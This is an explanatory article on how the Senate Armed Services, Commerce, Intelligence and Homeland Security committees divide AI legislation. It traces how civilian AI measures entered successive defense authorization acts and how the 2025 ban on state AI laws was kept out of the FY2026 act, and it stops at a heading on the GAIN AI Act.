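# How the Senate Armed Services, Commerce, Intelligence and Homeland Security committees divide AI legislation

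## Which Senate committee handles which AI bill, and how the defense bill takes in other committees' work

The United States Senate has no committee for artificial intelligence (AI), so four committees divide most of the work on AI in national security and government operations. The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) oversees the Pentagon. The Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senate Commerce) covers civilian industry, research and technical standards. The Select Committee on Intelligence (Senate Intelligence) oversees the spy agencies, and the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC) oversees the federal bureaucracy and most of the Department of Homeland Security. A committee that receives a bill can hold hearings on it, amend it in a meeting called a markup, and report it to the full Senate, but most bills end because the committee takes no action.

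Congress reliably passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. The act is named for the fiscal year it covers, so Congress writes the FY2027 act in 2026. The FY2025 act was the sixty-fourth in a row, and the FY2026 act followed it. Partly because of that record, lawmakers frequently use the NDAA to carry legislation that belongs to other committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the act. Such provisions are called riders. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY24 NDAA Conference Executive Summary* describes that year's bill as "a legislative vehicle" for authorizations outside the NDAA's own subject, which the summary does not cover.

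Each committee has a chair from the majority party and a senior minority member, called the ranking member (the vice chair on Senate Intelligence). Republicans hold the chairs in the 119th Congress (2025–2026). The leaders, chair first, are Roger Wicker and Jack Reed on SASC, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell on Senate Commerce, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner on Senate Intelligence, and Rand Paul and Gary Peters on HSGAC.

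### What the Senate gave each committee

Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* lists the subjects each standing committee handles. Three of SASC's ten subjects bear on AI: the "common defense", the Department of Defense and the military departments "generally", and "military research and development". Senate Commerce's claim to civilian AI rests on five of its nineteen subjects: interstate commerce, communications, the regulation of consumer products and services, science and technology policy, and "standards and measurement". That last subject covers the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models.

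Senate Intelligence is not in those lists. The Senate created it in 1976 through Senate Resolution 400, whose amended text appears in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The resolution gives the committee jurisdiction over the Director of National Intelligence, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the intelligence activities of every other department. It also names the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, a provision about it falls under both Senate Intelligence and Senate Armed Services. Senate Intelligence also authorizes the spy agencies' funding in its own annual bill, the Intelligence Authorization Act.

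HSGAC got its present form in October 2004, when the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004) renamed the Committee on Governmental Affairs and gave it jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security. The resolution excluded the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration, the Secret Service, the federal law enforcement training center, the immigration agencies' work, customs revenue and trade functions, and flood insurance. For everything else in the department, HSGAC's jurisdiction was to "supersede" that of any other committee. Harry Reid, then a Democratic leader, explained in the Congressional Record that only the paragraph on Homeland Security gave the committee new jurisdiction. The rest of the list, including the civil service, government information and the organization of the executive branch, restated what Governmental Affairs already had. Those older items are the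 basis of HSGAC's claim to jurisdiction over rules on how federal agencies use AI.

The Senate never amended Rule XXV to match the 2004 resolution. The printed rule still lists a Committee on Governmental Affairs, with no mention of homeland security, and cites the resolution in a footnote.

None of these lists of subjects mentions artificial intelligence or cybersecurity. HSGAC has jurisdiction over domestic cybersecurity because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is not among the exceptions. If a bill gave CISA's duties to the Energy Department, the 2004 grant would give HSGAC little claim to jurisdiction.

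### How a bill reaches a committee

Senate Rule XVII refers, or assigns, a newly introduced bill to the committee with jurisdiction over "the subject matter which predominates" in it. Oleszek (2021) explains in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that the predominant subject is generally the one the text treats at greatest length. Bills with even a small tax provision are an exception and go to the Finance Committee. The presiding officer formally makes referrals, but the Parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, decides nearly all of them without floor discussion. Past referrals of similar bills guide the choice.

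Oleszek illustrates the test with forestry. A bill mainly about trees on private or state land goes to the Agriculture Committee, and one mainly about trees on federal land goes to Energy and Natural Resources, even if each has some provisions on the other kind of land. The committee receives the whole bill, including parts that would fall outside its jurisdiction as separate bills.

The Senate rarely sends one bill to two committees. Doing so ordinarily takes unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects. Since 1977 the majority and minority leaders have also been able to move jointly to send a bill to more than one committee, but Oleszek found that, as of 2021, no leaders appeared to have done so.

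Under S.Res. 400, when Senate Intelligence reports a bill containing defense matter, the SASC chair can demand that it be referred to SASC next. This is called sequential referral, and it doesn't require anyone's consent. SASC then has ten days of session to consider the defense matter, plus five if a party leader asks for them, after which the bill moves on automatically. SASC can propose amendments but cannot change the bill's text. Matters concerning the Director of National Intelligence or the CIA are exempt from referral. The 1976 draft gave SASC more time. A witness described a 30-day referral period in the U.S. Senate's *Establish a Senate Select Committee*, the record of a SASC hearing on that draft.

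Every standing committee has this right over Senate Intelligence's bills, and Senate Intelligence can also demand a SASC bill that touches intelligence. Senate Commerce has no equivalent right over SASC bills. If SASC reports a defense bill with a section on civilian AI standards, Cruz cannot call the bill into his committee for a ten-day review. He has to defend his committee's jurisdiction on the Senate floor or in the negotiations with the House.

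### One aim, six committees

The table applies the Senate's texts to six imaginary bills, each with one provision meant to protect the weights of frontier AI models from theft. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

| What the bill would do | Likely committee | Basis |
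|---|---|---|
| Make the Pentagon's AI contractors guard their weights | SASC | Department of Defense (Rule XXV) |
| Direct CAISI to write a security standard for weights | Senate Commerce | Standards and measurement; technology policy (Rule XXV) |
| Require the NSA to warn developers of foreign spying | Senate Intelligence, with SASC able to demand the bill afterwards | Intelligence activities of the NSA (S.Res. 400) |
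| Require CISA to help developers defend their networks | HSGAC | Department of Homeland Security (S.Res. 445) |
| Require a license to send weights abroad | Banking | Export controls (Rule XXV) |
| Let developers share threat information without antitrust liability | Judiciary | Unlawful restraints and monopolies (Rule XXV) |

A senator can usually steer a bill to a particular committee by how they draft it. A bill with four pages on CAISI and one on Pentagon contracts should go to Senate Commerce, but if those proportions were reversed, it should go to SASC. A bill that included a tax credit for secure data centers would go to Finance, whatever else it contained.

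The choice also changes who has to comply. A contract clause binds only companies that sell to the Pentagon, an export license binds only those that send weights out of the country, and a CAISI standard binds nobody unless another law makes it compulsory. A developer that keeps its weights in the country and sells only to private customers could avoid all three. To bind that developer, a drafter would most naturally turn to interstate commerce, which is Senate Commerce's subject. SASC can quickly write strict security rules into a bill that is likely to pass, but its own jurisdiction covers only the Pentagon's suppliers and the common defense.

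The Banking and Judiciary committees, in the last two rows, have formal claims as strong as the other committees', though they seldom come up in general discussion of AI policy. Banking's list includes "export controls" and "defense production" as separate items. The committee uses its authority over export controls to address AI, as in its hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, subtitled "Oversight of U.S. Export Controls". That authority is also why it was news when Banking chair Tim Scott supported chip controls in the FY2027 NDAA, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed. Judiciary's list covers patents, copyrights, civil liberties and monopolies.

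### The NDAA in SASC

In the usual calendar described by the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, the president's budget request arrives in February or somewhat later, and hearings follow. SASC's seven subcommittees, including those for cybersecurity and emerging threats, then mark up their portions of the bill before the full committee assembles it. SASC does nearly all of this markup in closed session. For FY2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), six of the seven subcommittees met in closed session on June 8 and 9, and the full committee voted 18–9 on June 10 to report the bill.

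Paragraph 5 of Senate Rule XV, added in 1977, looks like a barrier to riders at this stage because it lets a senator raise a point of order against a committee amendment that contains "any significant matter" outside that committee's jurisdiction. In a speech that Oleszek quotes, Rules Committee chairman Howard Cannon explained that committees had been attaching amendments to bills outside their own fields. Once such an amendment became law, later proposals to change it tended to go to the committee that had written it, so a committee could expand its jurisdiction by writing the first law on a subject. The same incentive applies to AI, where much of the law is still unwritten.

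The rule has little effect on the NDAA, however. It covers amendments that a committee reports to an existing bill, and SASC normally reports an *original bill*, which the committee drafts itself and no senator has introduced before. Senators cannot raise the Rule XV point of order against an original bill. Even where the rule does apply, a senator can offer the same text again as a floor amendment.

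Custom governs overlaps between committees more than the formal rules do. Rule XXV lets committees report on matters "within their respective jurisdictions", and a committee that plans to go further usually consults the committee responsible for that subject. If the two cannot agree, Oleszek notes, the bill would probably sit on the Senate's calendar until they do.

The House Armed Services Committee has a stricter practice. Members who want to offer an amendment on another committee's subject typically need a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. The committee applies the same requirement to its own draft. In a 2017 letter in the Congressional Record (2017), the Education and the Workforce Committee let the defense bill proceed on the understanding that this would not set a precedent against its jurisdiction, and asked for seats in any conference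 with the Senate. The letters are a committee practice, but a chair who refuses to provide one has the formal power to delay the bill through sequential referral.

Senators who sit on more than one committee can also bring one committee's language to another. Senator Gary Peters is the clearest case. His office's *Committee Assignments* page lists him as ranking member of HSGAC and a member of both SASC and Senate Commerce. He can propose HSGAC's language in SASC's closed markup, where HSGAC itself has no role. Cotton chairs Senate Intelligence and sits on SASC, and Wicker chairs SASC and sits on Senate Commerce.

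S.Res. 400 requires some of this overlap. It reserves two seats on Senate Intelligence for members of SASC and two for members of Judiciary. Since the 2004 changes, it has also made SASC's chair and ranking member, now Wicker and Reed, nonvoting members of Senate Intelligence. It reserves no seats for members of Senate Commerce or HSGAC. Memberships also change during a Congress. Ashley Moody joined SASC in March 2026 after Markwayne Mullin left the Senate to run the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Chairman Wicker Welcomes Sen. Ashley Moody as Newest Member*, 2026).

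### The Senate floor and the manager's amendment

The Senate has no general rule that an amendment must relate to the bill it amends, so a senator can in principle offer an amendment on AI or housing to a defense bill. The main exception applies after cloture, the vote by which three-fifths of the Senate, typically 60 senators, limits debate. Rule XXII then allows only germane amendments, a narrow test that most riders would fail. The Senate can also require germane amendments by unanimous consent.

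The larger obstacle is getting a vote at all. Senators normally agree on a list of amendments by unanimous consent, so one senator can hold up everyone else's amendments by objecting. The FY2026 bill stalled from early September 2025 as senators who wanted votes on their own amendments objected to moving forward. Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025) reports that senators ended the delay by agreeing to vote on 17 amendments separately and 48 less controversial ones as a package. The Senate passed the bill 77–20 that same night, October 9. Party leaders had kept similar control of the floor in 2020. Legislative Procedure's *The NDAA Amendment Process* found amendments "tightly controlled" throughout that debate, although the Senate voted 86–14 for cloture.

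Some years the bill does not get that far. On July 14, 2026, a cloture vote on taking up the FY2027 bill failed, 50–46.

The package of 48 was a manager's amendment, a set of agreed amendments that the senators in charge of the bill (here SASC's chair and ranking member) offer together. Most riders added in the Senate enter this way, because few can win a separate vote. The R Street Institute's *The NDAA Amendment Process* describes an earlier round, in which SASC's leaders first settled the package between themselves. The two parties' cloakrooms then "hotlined" it, notifying every senator's office and waiting for objections. Formally, such a package needs unanimous consent or a vote. By custom, the managers also seek approval from the committees whose subjects an amendment touches. A committee chair who disapproves can block unanimous consent by objecting, as any senator can.

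A manager's amendment can influence negotiations with the House even if the Senate never adopts it. In September 2024, Reed filed one for himself and Wicker that combined 93 amendments to the FY2025 bill (Congressional Research Service, 2024). SASC's leaders said the package and the committee's bill would together be the basis for talks with the House. Senators could therefore get their amendments into the negotiations without a floor vote.

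### Negotiation with the House and the four-corners agreement

Both chambers must pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee negotiates it, with members mostly from the two Armed Services committees and sometimes from other committees whose subjects are in the bill. Senate Rule XXVIII forbids conferees to add matter that neither chamber sent them. But the rule applies only to conference reports, and Congress has often skipped the conference, as it did for FY2022, FY2023 and FY2025. In those years the armed services leaders negotiated informally, so the rule did not restrict what they could add.

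The four-corners agreement matters most at this stage. Under this custom, a provision outside the armed services committees' jurisdiction goes into the NDAA only if four people agree: the chair and ranking member of the relevant Senate committee and their House counterparts. For a CAISI standard, those would be the leaders of Senate Commerce and the House Science Committee. A rider that combined the standard with an export license would also need the leaders of Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs to agree, making eight people in all.

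The custom is older than the disputes over AI. The chairs and ranking members of the two chambers' natural resources committees negotiated the large public lands package in the FY2015 NDAA, according to a House summary of that bill, *H.R. 3979*. Mike Rogers, who chairs House Armed Services, stated the custom plainly in November 2025, when he cited it against a ban on state AI laws in remarks reported in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

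The Senate's standing rules do not include the requirement, and a senator cannot raise a point of order because one of the four refused. The armed services leaders, who decide what goes into the final text, follow it because they do not want to lose votes over another committee's dispute. If they and the party leaders included a rider over a chair's objection, the chair's remaining option would be to fight the whole defense bill. Senators cannot amend a conference report once the negotiators finish, so those who dislike one rider can try to deny the bill the 60 votes for cloture or vote against all of it.

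## 2018 to 2024: civilian AI law enters through the defense bill

As of June 2025, Congress had given no agency broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had passed mostly narrower provisions, many of them in the NDAA. The armed services committees wrote the military provisions. The measures in the table came from other committees or began as bills that the Senate had referred to other committees.

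| NDAA | Measure | Where it came from | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019, §1051 | National Security Commission on AI | Senate version referred to Senate Commerce | A temporary commission |
| FY2021, Division E | National AI Initiative Act | House Science | White House science office and research agencies |
| FY2023, §§7221–7228 | Advancing American AI Act | HSGAC | Mostly civilian agencies |
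| FY2023, §6721 | Reports and audits on AI in intelligence work | Intelligence committees | Intelligence agencies |
| FY2025, §6504 | AI Security Center | Senate Intelligence | NSA |

### A commission in the FY2019 act

In May 2018 Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, a companion to a House bill by Representative Elise Stefanik. Ernst sat on SASC, but the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. The referral was reasonable because the commission was to study competitiveness, research funding, worker training and data standards as well as military uses.

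Three months later Congress created the commission through section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA. Ernst's bill had proposed funding the commission with up to $10 million from the Pentagon's authorization for that year, which made the defense bill a natural place for it. The NDAA let the leaders of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in both chambers choose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, but gave HSGAC no appointments.

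According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), the enacted version gave the commission a broad mandate, from the international law of military AI to the sharing of training data. The commission could only make recommendations, but later defense bills drew on its work. For example, *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) reports that the FY2023 act authorized $75 million for the Pentagon's advanced research agency to carry out commission recommendations.

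### The National AI Initiative Act

The FY2021 NDAA contained a civilian research law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) called the NDAA's AI provisions the most substantial federal AI legislation to that point. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, who led the House Science Committee, introduced the original version of the act in March 2020. Kendra Horn, a member of both House Science and House Armed Services, then offered an amendment based on it during the Armed Services markup, as the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020) recounts.

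A similar Senate bill had been in Senate Commerce since May 2019, according to BillTrack50. Its sponsor, Martin Heinrich, who then sat on SASC, had drafted an amendment to add his *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* to the FY2020 defense bill, but the effort failed. House Science may have used the NDAA because the Senate bill had not moved and Johnson and Lucas had about ten months left in that Congress.

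The Senate's FY2021 defense bill had no equivalent of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, so the act's inclusion depended on the conference with the House. Negotiators kept the act and its funding levels but removed wording about the creation of "voluntary standards", according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). The association did not know why, but guessed that Senate Commerce might be planning its own bill on AI standards.

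The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) directs the president to run a national AI initiative until 2031. It creates a coordinating office under the White House science office and an advisory committee appointed by the Commerce secretary. The act also authorized nearly $4.8 billion over five years for AI research at the National Science Foundation, $1.15 billion at the Energy Department and $390 million at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These sums were ceilings, and Congress still had to appropriate the money separately. The most important provision for private companies required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

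An annual budget report goes to eight Senate committees, including SASC, Senate Commerce, Senate Intelligence and HSGAC. The initiative has no authority to direct intelligence activities or change the classification of intelligence. Both provisions reflect the division among committees.

President Trump vetoed the FY2021 bill. He had demanded that it repeal Section 230, which protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post. Section 230 is a communications law and so falls under Senate Commerce's jurisdiction. Neither chamber was willing to repeal it in a defense bill. The House overrode the veto 322–87 and the Senate 81–13, and the NDAA became law with a research program that the civilian committees supported.

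### HSGAC's rules for federal agencies

Gary Peters and Rob Portman, then the chair and ranking member of HSGAC, introduced the Advancing American AI Act in April 2021. Their committee approved it within three weeks but did not formally report it to the Senate until December 19, 2022, according to Congress Docket. By then both chambers had passed a modified version in the FY2023 NDAA, which took the place of a separate vote on the Senate floor.

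The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives most of the work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. OMB must require agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where law and policy allow. It also had to select four new uses for pilot projects. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write policies for buying and using AI.

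Another provision gave OMB a year to find a way to make federal AI contracts address privacy, data ownership and security, including how to protect training data, algorithms and other components from misuse or unauthorized changes. The provision could affect private developers, but only those selling to the government, and it expires in December 2027.

HSGAC's act mostly avoids the subjects that SASC and Senate Intelligence oversee, since its inventory requirement exempts the Pentagon and the whole act exempts the intelligence agencies. OMB briefs HSGAC and two House committees. Commentary published by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the inventories as extending to civilian agencies a list that an earlier NDAA had required from the Pentagon. HSGAC also took its definition of AI from section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, which Congress wrote for the Pentagon. The National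 AI Initiative Act, part of another NDAA, defines AI differently.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) could also get AI measures enacted without the defense bill. Congress passed the earlier AI in Government Act as part of a spending law in December 2020. Peters and Portman also wrote the Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, which created AI training for federal employees who buy and manage the technology. It became law as a standalone bill in October 2022. Even this modest bill took ten months to go from Senate passage in December 2021 to the president's signature.

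### Intelligence bills inside the NDAA

Congress often attaches the entire Intelligence Authorization Act to the NDAA, as it did for FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025, so Senate Intelligence does not have to get each AI provision into the defense bill separately. The FY2021 and FY2022 intelligence acts passed in spending laws instead.

Section 6721 of the FY2023 NDAA came from that year's intelligence bill. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022), it required intelligence officials to report on their agencies' efforts to adopt AI, and inspectors general to audit those efforts within two years. Section 6717 required the Director of National Intelligence to set a policy for measuring whether employees use the AI software their agencies buy. Neither section regulated the companies that developed the software.

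Senate Commerce had AI provisions in the same NDAA, but they concerned the Coast Guard, which the committee oversees. Section 11226 required the Coast Guard to write an AI plan and send it to Senate Commerce and a House committee.

The FY2024 act was Congress's only successful effort to make new AI policy in 2023, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023). The Senate's version included a package of four AI amendments. One created a program for outsiders to look for flaws in the Pentagon's AI systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*.

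### Senate Commerce's bills in 2024

Senate Commerce approved ten AI bills on July 31, 2024, after pulling several of them from a markup in May. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), Mintz considered the bills unlikely to pass because little time was left in that Congress. It expected Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to try to attach AI provisions to must-pass legislation. DLA Piper (2024) named the NDAA as a possible route.

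The most important of these bills for frontier AI was the Future of AI Innovation Act, by Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young. It would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. The Biden administration had created the institute inside NIST, and it later became CAISI. The institute would have helped develop voluntary standards and tests, according to a committee summary, but it would have had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

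Ted Cruz, then the ranking member, nevertheless opposed the bill as an extension of President Biden's approach to regulation. At the markup he tried to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). MeriTalk quoted his objection that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". The bill had support from both parties and from industry, but under the four-corners agreement it needed Cruz's consent to join the NDAA.

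All the relevant committees had agreed to the 93 proposals in Reed and Wicker's manager's amendment that September, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed and Wicker File Manager's Package*. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists these AI items from the package:

- a Pentagon center for AI-enabled weapons, which Schumer proposed;
- a Pentagon computing program for military AI;
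- a requirement that Americans notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese AI and other technologies, based on a bill by John Cornyn;
- an AI Security Center at the NSA, from the intelligence bill;
- procedures for AI companies and outside researchers to warn the government about security threats, also from the intelligence bill.

The Future of AI Innovation Act was not among them. After the November election, its supporters kept trying to get it into the final NDAA. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that members of both parties, including House Republican Jay Obernolte, were optimistic. Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were working on an AI package for a year-end bill, but it "didn't materialize", according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). Axios attributed the failure of several AI measures to a few Republican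 senators, including Cruz.

The CREATE AI Act, another of the ten Commerce bills, also failed to get into the FY2025 NDAA, as K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reported. The bill would have made permanent a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, an idea that the FY2021 NDAA had created a task force to study.

Senate Commerce formally reported the Future of AI Innovation Act on December 18, 2024, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The Senate passed the NDAA without the bill the same day.

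### What the FY2025 act included

The final act did include the NSA's AI Security Center. Section 6504 directs the center to write guidance on attacks against AI systems and to promote secure use of AI in national security systems. Section 225, which came from SASC's own bill, directs a Pentagon council to identify AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and to develop strategies against unauthorized access. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* welcomed both provisions, along with a policy statement on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. None of these provisions requires private developers to secure their models.

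The executive branch had already set up both the NSA center and the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in each case the proposed law would mainly have confirmed an existing body that wrote guidance. The center was part of an intelligence bill whose committees had agreed to its inclusion in the NDAA. The institute needed the consent of Senate Commerce's leaders, and Cruz opposed it, so it was left out of the NDAA even though its role was voluntary.

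The same act did cover some of Senate Commerce's subjects. It authorized up to $500 million for regional Tech Hubs, a Commerce Department program to develop technology industries around the country.

### The Romney–Reed proposal

Reed, the chair of SASC, co-sponsored the strictest Senate AI proposal of 2024. In April, Mitt Romney, Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing frontier AI from helping people carry out biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they were general-purpose or meant for work in those fields. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training such a model and get a license from it before releasing the model.

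The framework left open whether that body should be a new interagency group, part of the Commerce or Energy Department, or a new agency. In December the senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would have put an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. By then negotiators had finished the FY2025 NDAA.

Reed's position on SASC would have helped with a rule for Pentagon contractors, but under the proposal a civilian department would have licensed civilian products. The proposal therefore fell to Senate Commerce, which Cruz was about to chair.

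### Binding rules and committee objections

Most outside AI measures that entered the NDAA from FY2019 to FY2025 created offices, research programs, reports or duties for federal agencies, and the responsible committees generally agreed to them. Organizational and research measures could still fail without that agreement, as the AI Safety Institute and CREATE AI bills did.

Provisions with wide Senate support could also fail. In July 2023 senators voted 91–6 to add Cornyn's investment notification rule to the FY2024 NDAA. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final act. The rule was also in the September 2024 package, but Congress again left it out of the NDAA and did not enact a version until the FY2026 act.

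The main exception is a restriction on Chinese chips in the FY2023 NDAA. Section 5949 bars federal agencies from buying electronics with chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC, the largest. Schumer and Cornyn sponsored the proposal, and business groups fought it because companies would have had to trace the chips in their products. Lawmakers softened it before it became law. The ban takes effect in December 2027, five years after enactment, and Stanford HAI notes that several department heads can waive it for national security. A contested, binding rule could therefore pass in the NDAA, in this case as a condition on government purchases.

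## 2025: a ban on state AI laws is kept out and security rules for Pentagon AI suppliers go in

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025. The law omits two of the year's most disputed AI proposals: a ban on state AI laws, which President Trump wanted in the bill, and a restriction on chip exports, which the Senate had already passed.

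### The moratorium in the tax bill

The ban, usually called a moratorium, was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. It began in the House version of the 2025 tax and spending bill, which passed 215–214 on May 22. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, that version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. State laws with criminal penalties were exempt.

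Senate Commerce chair Ted Cruz took up the idea. The tax bill was moving under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to spending and revenue, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. His version offered states $500 million for AI development but denied it to those that heavily regulated AI companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise* 2025). Democrats argued that the wording would also have let the Commerce Department take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the broadband program.

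Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban, to shorten it to five years. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of Senate Commerce, called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). Cruz therefore voted to remove his own proposal, so the vote is a poor measure of how many senators oppose preemption. The moratorium failed even though the bill containing it needed neither Democratic votes nor a four-corners agreement.

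### The November attempt

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that leaders were considering the NDAA as a new vehicle for the ban (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). The next day Trump told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Insurance Journal, 2025). Cruz and Scalise circulated language among lawmakers, according to an Axios report cited in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025).

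By then both chambers had passed their defense bills without preemption, and Scalise had released no text, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The proposal could get into the final bill only through the negotiations between the chambers, where the four-corners custom applies.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of House Armed Services, cited that custom when he opposed the ban. He told Politico, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, that an outside provision can join the defense bill once the "four corners" of the responsible committees accept it, and that he understood they had not. Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce were the natural committees for a law displacing state regulation of commercial AI. Cruz supported the ban, but Cantwell had led the fight against the moratorium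 in July.

Jack Reed, the ranking member of SASC, objected to the policy. He told Semafor that states had to take the lead because Washington had not managed to write suitable legislation. He said he would "absolutely" try to keep the moratorium out, but expected the question to go up to the party leaders. SASC's chair, Roger Wicker, declined to comment.

Senate Democrats also had the votes to block the whole defense bill, which needed 60 votes for cloture. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on Senate Commerce, called the ban "a poison pill". Markey and Warren (2025) urged their Democratic colleagues to oppose any NDAA that contained it. On December 1, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that congressional leaders were unwilling to let the dispute stop the bill from passing. Scalise conceded the next day that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit".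 MeriTalk reported that the final text, which House Armed Services released on December 7, contained no preemption of state AI laws.

The effect of the custom is hard to separate from the shortage of votes. Rogers cited the custom, and later told Politico that the proposal did not have enough support. If Cantwell had agreed to a compromise, she would have supplied the missing consent and probably some of the missing Democratic votes. But the custom did let Rogers refuse a request from his own party's president without taking a position on state AI laws.

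Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), Cantwell objected that the order threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts. House Republican leaders promised in March 2026 to pursue legislation, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

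### Arguments about the policy and about the rider

Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. The China argument also gave them a reason to put the ban in a defense bill, and their practical reason was that the NDAA would pass. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill. An AI proposal left out of it therefore often has no other way to become law. Riders can also produce good law. Basumallik and colleagues give the example of the Nunn–Lugar program, which began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill and helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.

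Opponents said the ban would remove state protections before Congress had replaced them. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a coalition of unions, civil rights groups and consumer groups warned the armed services leaders that companies could escape responsibility even for harm they should have foreseen. Some Republicans objected on states' rights grounds. In remarks carried by The Washington Stand, Senator Josh Hawley argued that Republican-led states had passed many of the laws at risk.

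The objections to using the NDAA for the moratorium would apply to any late rider. Nine House Democrats, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ross (2025), called the moratorium inconsistent with the NDAA's purpose and asked for "regular order", meaning committee work and floor debate on a separate bill. The ban's sponsors had not published it, so nobody outside the negotiations could assess its length or exceptions. Even after publication, members would have had little time to review it. The released version of the final NDAA ran to more than 3,000 pages, and the Senate passed the bill ten days after the text appeared.

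Few participants applied the same rule to all riders. Elizabeth Warren signed the letter against a "last-minute" moratorium, but she also co-sponsored the chip-export rider and celebrated when the Senate added it to the same defense bill. The White House supported the moratorium and opposed the chip rider. Warren could point to a real difference in procedure, since the Senate had passed the chip measure with its text in public view, but the measure was still dropped.

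### The GAIN AI Act

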